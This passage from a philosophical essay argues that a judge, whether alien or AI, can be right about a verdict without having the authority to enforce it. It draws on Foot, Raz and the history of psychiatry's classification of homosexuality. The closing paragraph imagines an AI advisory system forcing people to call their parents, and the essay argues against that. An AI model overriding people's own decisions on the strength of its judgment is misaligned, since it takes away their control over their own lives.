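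Williams also calls it an illusion that credentials from outside the human enterprise could license or condemn it. This objection doesn't apply to a non-human judge who, as Foot's view requires, judges human beings by the human standard, just as a botanist judges an oak by what oaks need. The aliens' harshest verdict, that the universe would be better off without human beings, doesn't apply that standard. Even if that were true, it wouldn't make any human being defective, just as a wolf isn't a bad wolf because sheep farmers would prefer a world without wolves.

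### Being right without having the authority

Even if the aliens are right about every prejudice they want to remove, they may lack the authority to remove them. Authority is the standing to make a verdict binding on other people, and a judge can be competent without having it. Raz's Catholic expert was in this position, and so is a spectator who can see that the ball crossed the line but can't award the goal. The American Psychiatric Association had authority over its manual while the manual was wrong about homosexuality, and Kameny, an astronomer who was right about it, had none.

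Deciding that something is wrong with someone also doesn't settle how others may treat him. One of Hooker's volunteers had taught college for many years, but his career ended when the police found him with another man in circumstances they thought suspicious. Even if the psychiatrists had been right that he was ill, that wouldn't have meant he couldn't teach. Spitzer noted that the diagnosis had forced gay people to prove they were competent and reliable, and added that people with genuine disorders shouldn't irrationally lose their civil rights either.

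People also have good reason to want the power to refuse. They may be unable to tell aliens who are right from aliens who are confidently mistaken, and if the aliens alter people's minds, there may be nobody left to object. On Foot's account, a good human will is one that responds to reasons. If the aliens deleted a man's hatred of his neighbours without giving him a reason to change, he would be easier to live with, but he wouldn't have seen what was wrong with hating them.

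Sometimes anyone may step in. An outsider that saw a man whipping a slave could be right to stop him, but its right to do so would come from the slave's claim not to be whipped, not from its skill as a judge. The same claim would justify a human passer-by just as much.

The AI system that advises the council has no comparable reason to force anyone to phone home. It can report that the parents are lonely, repeat, with their permission, what they said, and answer the children's objections. If the children still phone only once a month, the system may be right that they are neglecting their parents, but that doesn't entitle it to make family decisions for them.
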